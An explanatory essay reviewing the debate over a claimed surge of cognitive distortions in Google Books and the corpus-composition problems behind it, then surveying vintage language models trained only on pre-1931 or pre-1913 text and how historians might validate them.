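Depressed people often think about themselves in exaggerated and overly negative ways, as in "I am a loser". Therapists call such patterns cognitive distortions. In *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades* (2021), Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues looked for traces of these distortions in more than 14 million English, Spanish and German books. A panel of therapy experts listed 241 English phrases of one to five words, including "I am a", "everyone thinks" and "will be". Earlier research had found that depressed people used these phrases on social media more than other people did. The researchers counted each phrase regardless of what followed it, so "I am a lady" counted as much as "I am a loser".

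They divided each phrase's yearly count by the number of sentences published that year, then converted the result, x, into a z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of that phrase's own yearly rates from 1895 to 2019. In American books, the typical z-score fell for most of the twentieth century and reached its lowest point in 1978. It then rose to almost two standard deviations above nearly all earlier levels. A similar rise began in Spanish books in 1984 and in German ones in 2007, and German books also showed peaks around the two world wars.

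Bollen and colleagues suggested that large populations might be under growing stress, perhaps from inequality, the financial crisis or social media. They did not claim to have found the cause and acknowledged that the mental health of authors may not reflect that of society.

A z-score shows how unusual a phrase's rate is in a given year compared with its rate in other years, but not how large the change is. If the rate had always stayed within a few per cent of its average, a 5% rise could be two standard deviations.

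### How a trend can appear when no genre changes

*Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions* (Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald, 2021), a letter to the same journal, attributed the surge to changes in Google's collection. According to Broadstreet's *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021), Google scanned older books in libraries but got newer ones through agreements with publishers, and the mix changed dramatically around 2000. The newer books included much more fiction, as well as reprints of very old works. Schmidt noticed that "thou" and "thy" became more common around 2016, though people had surely not started saying them again.

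Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues, including Bollen, estimated in *The rise and fall of rationality in language* (2021) that fiction made up about 5% of Google's English corpus until 1975 and about 35% in recent years.

Suppose that a phrase such as "I am a" occurs 300 times per million words in fiction and 100 times in nonfiction, and that neither rate ever changes. If s is the share of fiction, the rate in the whole corpus is

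300s + 100(1 − s).

When s rises from 5% to 35%, the rate rises from 110 to 170 per million words. The phrase becomes 55% more common in the corpus, although novelists and historians each use it as often as before.

### What the authors' reply establishes

In *A robust surge of cognitive distortions in historical language*, Bollen and colleagues defended their result by pointing out that they had compared the experts' phrases with a null model, a baseline that shows what to expect if nothing special is happening. They built the baseline from 10,000 sets of 241 phrases drawn at random from Google's data. Each set had the same mix of phrase lengths as the experts' list and, like the corpus, favoured recent language. The experts' phrases rose well above this baseline. Bollen and colleagues argued that the comparison controlled for changes in the kinds of books in the corpus.

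The baseline doesn't control for a shift towards fiction, however, because nobody matched the random phrases to the experts' phrases by genre. A second phrase, perhaps "in accordance with", might occur 100 times per million words in fiction and 300 times in nonfiction. As the share of fiction rises from 5% to 35%, its overall rate would fall from 290 to 230, and the average for the two phrases would stay at 200. A random set with both kinds of phrase can therefore stay flat while phrases typical of fiction become more common. A better baseline would use random phrases that are as overrepresented in fiction as the experts' phrases.

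Another part of the reply is more persuasive. Bollen and colleagues calculated that their phrases are about 43% more common in fiction than in English books overall, and that the growth of fiction would have raised the phrases' frequency by only 16% between 1980 and 2019. That figure is plausible. With fiction growing from 5% to 35%, the expected rise is 14% if the 43% describes the start of the period and 25% if it describes the end. They say the observed rise was much larger, but their charts show it in standard deviations, which cannot be compared directly with 16%.

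They also subtracted the books that Google labels as fiction and repeated the analysis. The new curve looked much like the old one. If labelled fiction had been the only cause, the rise should have disappeared, so this is evidence that something else contributed, though it doesn't show how much.

Google's label misses some fiction. Scheffer and colleagues warn that the remaining books "cannot be considered free of fiction". If the label misses one novel in five in the example above, the phrase's rate still rises from about 102 to 119 per million words after the subtraction.

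Z-scores also hide differences in the size of these rises. Each curve is measured against its own variation, so a rise from 102 to 119 can look almost the same as one from 110 to 170. Similar curves therefore don't show that the rise was equally large with and without fiction. Percentages would have allowed a better comparison.

Other genres may have changed as well. Scheffer and colleagues listed words that became rarer as emotional language surged in Google's English books, including "secretary", "council", "attorney", "committee" and the names of most months. These words look like they come from official reports, which university libraries keep but commercial publishers rarely sell. If memoirs and self-help books replaced those reports, personal phrases would become more common in nonfiction too.

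Scheffer and colleagues found some evidence from outside Google Books. They compared words related to intuition and feeling, such as "believe" and "hope", with words related to reasoning, such as "analysis" and "method". In the *New York Times*, as in books, the balance moved towards reasoning for more than a century and then back. This suggests that some published writing did become more personal, although changes in the newspaper's mix of news, reviews and advice could also explain the shift. The comparison did not include the 241 phrases associated with depression.

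Even a real change in style may not reflect a change in mood. A GreaterWrong post with the same title as the first study points out that "I", "me" and "my" also became rarer in books during the twentieth century and more common in the twenty-first. More first-person narration would produce more instances of "I am a", whatever the narrators' moods. People may also have become more willing to write about distress they had always felt. Even if depressed people use certain phrases more than their contemporaries do, a period in which everyone uses those phrases more isn't necessarily a more depressed one.

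The phrases did become more common in Google's collection, and the dispute does not change that. The growth of labelled fiction probably explains part, but not all, of the increase. The evidence does not show that people became more depressed or began to think in more distorted ways.

### A library with one copy of each book

Other researchers had already warned against this kind of inference. In *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) compared Google's corpus to a library that holds one copy of each book. A bestseller counts no more than a book hardly anyone read, and a prolific author can noticeably affect the word counts. "Frodo", the hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, first appears in the fiction corpus in the mid-1950s and then becomes rarer apart from a few spikes. These counts don't measure how many people went on to read about him.

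To find out what had changed in the corpus, Pechenick and colleagues compared the word frequencies of different years and decades using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of frequencies and M is their average, it equals

½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that also appears in a language model's loss. The result is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 bit if they have no words in common. The researchers then worked out which words contributed most to the difference.

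Many of these words came from scientific writing, which took up a growing share of the corpus during the twentieth century. In the 1960s, for example, "Figure" with a capital letter, as in "Figure 3", became more common than "figure". Of the English datasets that Pechenick and colleagues examined, only the 2012 version of the fiction corpus was largely free of this problem. They concluded that most existing claims about culture based on Google Books were questionable.

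Bollen and colleagues argued that this work supported their conclusion, because more technical writing should make personal phrases rarer. But Pechenick and colleagues only studied the years up to 2000. If the share of science grew before then and the share of fiction grew afterwards, personal phrases would become rarer and then more common, which is roughly the pattern in American books.

The German peaks around the world wars need similar caution, because publishers produced fewer books during the wars, possibly of different kinds. Bollen and colleagues treated the peaks as a sign that use of the phrases reflects hardship. Koplenig (2016) devoted a chapter of *Analyzing lexical change in diachronic corpora* to reconstructing the make-up of the German corpus during the Second World War, because Google does not release the information needed to check it. The researcher Simon DeDeo, quoted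 in a Santa Fe Institute article, gives a similar warning about the "unknown unknowns" of such a database.

### What historical psychologists propose

In *Historical Psychology*, Atari and Henrich think that old texts are worth studying despite the difficulties. Psychologists have experimental data for only about the last 75 years, mostly from a few rich countries, and the dead are a far more varied group than the people in those experiments. The paper describes three ways to study these "dead minds" and what can go wrong with each.

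- **Counting words from a list** is easy to understand, but researchers may pick words that support their hypothesis, and words change their meaning. Atari and Henrich note that the "rational" words in the study by Scheffer and colleagues, such as "analysis", are common in academic writing whatever the public is thinking.
- **Word embeddings** represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, so researchers can measure which ideas a period's writers associated with each other. In American text from around 1910, the adjectives closest to Chinese surnames included "barbaric", while by 1990 they included "inhibited". This method needs a separate set of embeddings for each period, and old corpora are often too small to provide one.
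- **Labelling by hand** means that people judge a sample of passages and a program learns to copy their judgements. People can catch meanings that a word list misses, but they may also apply present-day assumptions to the past.

Researchers can make all three methods more trustworthy by checking the results against records from outside the text. One group used US census data to check whether embeddings followed changes in the occupations of women and minorities. In another study that Atari and Henrich describe, Max Winkler measured how strongly the language of American newspapers emphasised strict social norms. By following individual newspapers over time, Winkler avoided mistaking the arrival of a new paper for a change in attitudes. When unemployment rose by one percentage point, the emphasis on strict norms rose by 6% of a standard deviation.

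Another remedy is to keep the mix of texts constant. Davies describes a historical corpus of American English in which, from the 1870s on, every decade has nearly the same proportions of fiction, magazines, newspapers and nonfiction books. The balance of subjects within nonfiction, such as religion and engineering, also stays roughly the same. If fiction always made up 20% of the corpus in the earlier example, the phrase's rate would be 140 per million words in every decade and the false trend would disappear. But a fixed mix doesn't make the writers typical of the population, and researchers still can't use it to distinguish a change in how novelists think from a change in what readers want from novels.

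### Language models trained only on old text

Word lists measure only what researchers thought to count. In a 2024 opinion article, the psychologist Michael Varnum and colleagues proposed the more flexible method of training language models on the writings of past societies and then giving the models psychological tests. For example, researchers could run the same economic games with simulated Vikings and Romans and compare how readily each group cooperates. The method is appealing because a model can use everything relevant in the corpus to answer questions that nobody asked at the time.

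Varnum and colleagues acknowledged that surviving texts come disproportionately from educated, high-status people. The problem is worse than in a modern corpus because few people could write for most of history, and families, churches and archives preserved only some of what they wrote. Court records include the words of servants and labourers, but usually as a clerk recorded them. A simulated Roman may therefore answer more like a senator than a farmer, and researchers can't survey Roman farmers to check.

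A vintage language model is trained only on text from before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930, the largest such model its developers knew of in April 2026. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court opinions. They chose that date because American copyright on works from 1930 has expired.

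Digital Humanities Now's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) stresses, however, that 1930 is a cutoff date. Much of talkie's training text is older, so the model's answers may mix the views of several generations. A historian who wants the outlook of 1930 would have to prompt the model with a date and check that its answers changed accordingly.

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on web text. The twin did better on standard tests, especially tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models scored similarly on basic language and arithmetic.

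Such a pair could help historians, since any difference between the models' answers must come from the training text rather than the design. But the two corpora differ in more than their date. One is largely edited, printed works, and the other is web pages. If talkie sounded more formal than its twin, that might be because books are more formal than websites. A twin trained on modern books, newspapers and patents would be a fairer comparison.

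Researchers at the University of Zurich are building a family of smaller models called Ranke-4B. According to daily.dev's summary, each has 4 billion parameters, the training data total 80 billion tokens, and the cutoff years are 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Historians could ask the 1913 and 1929 models the same question to look for changes after the First World War. The comparison would probably understate any change, because the 1929 model also learned from text written before 1913. In Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, the Zurich team describes the aim of such work as reconstructing "historical belief spaces", the range of things people of a period could believe.

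### Later knowledge and bad scans

Keeping later text out of a vintage model is difficult. A library catalogue may give the wrong date, or a modern editor may have added an introduction or footnotes to an old book. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to find documents containing anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. When they asked talkie who was president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some accurate details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

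Such leaks matter a great deal for questions about what people expected, because a model that has seen even a few accounts of the Second World War might make the people of 1930 seem to have foreseen it. In an online discussion, vintermann and DGoettlich (2025) both worried about this risk. DGoettlich, one of Ranke-4B's developers, said that the team drops documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when a document has several. The team also tests whether each model has learned facts from before its cutoff but not after. These tests can reveal a leak of well-known facts, but a change in attitude is harder to detect.

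Everything in talkie's corpus began on paper, and the programs that convert scanned pages into text make many mistakes. In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same amount of computation on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription programs based on language models are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts into the old text.

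Training a vintage base model to hold conversations adds more modern influence. Levine and colleagues started with question-and-answer pairs drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used a current model, Claude, to judge talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. After this process, an earlier version of talkie spoke in bullet-point lists. *Pretraining Language Models on Historical Text* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, a model trained on English from before 1913, with post-training designed to keep its answers consistent with the period. Researchers studying past attitudes can avoid the influence added by conversational training if they use a base model, though it is harder to question.

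### Can a modern model write like someone in 1914?

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so historians would save a lot of effort if a modern model could imitate writing from the past. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested this in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the year, and asked it to continue in the same style. For comparison, they trained a small model, GPT-1914, only on books from 1880 to 1914. A separate program, trained to estimate when a text appeared, then dated all the continuations.

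The estimated dates for GPT-1914's continuations were very close to those for the real books, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.006. For GPT-4o the divergence was 0.310, and most of its text seemed to come from the twenty-first century. Giving it twenty sample passages instead of one did not help (0.350). Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini (training it further) on about 2,000 passages from the period reduced the divergence to 0.002.

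The dating program probably relied on style, and text can sound old while containing modern ideas. Underwood and colleagues therefore chose 250 passages on subjects people understood differently at the time. One described beriberi, which doctors now attribute to a vitamin deficiency, as a fungal disease. Another imagined a colourful sunrise on the Moon, since nobody had yet seen a photograph of a place without an atmosphere. The researchers wrote a question for each passage and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the pairs, always testing it on questions left out of its training data.

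Three experts first judged whether individual answers were plausible for a writer in 1914. They found this hard and agreed with one another 79% of the time. Random judgments in the same proportions would have agreed about 56% of the time. In a second test, other experts saw the real passage alongside three models' answers and tried to identify it.

| Source of the answer | Judged plausible for 1914 | Chosen as the real passage |
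|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 80% | 30% |
| Real text from 1905–1914 | Not tested | 56% |

If the experts had been unable to tell the answers apart, they would have chosen each about 25% of the time. Fine-tuning cost only $29.50 and made the imitation much better, but the experts still preferred the real passage. Output from the models without fine-tuning was sometimes recognizable as imitation because it described something as "not yet known" in 1914.

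Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that reliable simulations may require training on period text from the start. Their evidence is incomplete, because they left GPT-1914 out of the tests with human judges, and its writing was less coherent than the larger models' writing. Newer models may also imitate the period better than GPT-4o did.

They suggest using historical models for experiments as well as imitation. Novels about independent "New Women" may have changed attitudes to marriage in the early twentieth century, but historians cannot rerun the century without them. Historians could instead train one model with these novels and another without, then compare what the two predict about marriage. The difference would show what the novels add to the written record, but readers' minds may not have changed in the same way, since a model learns from every book in its corpus and most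 people read only a few.

### What a vintage model could be checked against

Levine and colleagues made a first attempt to measure talkie's expectations of the future. They calculated how improbable the model rated almost 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. It rated events after 1930 as more improbable, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s. But a description can be improbable because it contains unfamiliar words such as "television", even if people in 1930 would have found the event itself easy to believe.

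Records of what people did would provide a better check. Researchers at Zurich and Mannheim have discussed using historical models to forecast elections, which would test the models against the choices of millions of voters, including many who never published anything. The elections would have to come after the training cutoff, because newspapers in the corpus printed the earlier results. Census returns, strike records and savings accounts could test other predictions, provided that the figures did not appear in the training text.

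Opinion polls more closely match the questions psychologists ask. Regular scientific polling began in the United States in the mid-1930s, too late for talkie but in time for the 1939 and 1946 versions of Ranke-4B. Those early polls also had sampling problems. Undigitised private letters and diaries could show whether a model predicts the opinions of people outside its corpus. Letters from factory workers would be a harder test than more novels.

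Researchers can also test the method on a period with good surveys. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* presents a series of models with monthly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. If the model for a given month cannot reproduce what surveys found that month, or can do so only for educated people, researchers have little reason to trust a similar model of 1913. Kozlowski and colleagues ran this kind of test by comparing a model from before the pandemic with later surveys.

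All these checks concern what people did, said or believed. To learn how people reached their beliefs, historians would need to know what would have happened under different circumstances. Atari and Henrich recommend natural experiments, in which an accident such as a drought or an arbitrary border affects some communities but not other, similar ones. A researcher could train a separate model on newspapers from each side of such a border and check whether the models' answers differ in the same way as the local records. This method can't answer most questions about people in the past, because no suitable accident happened.
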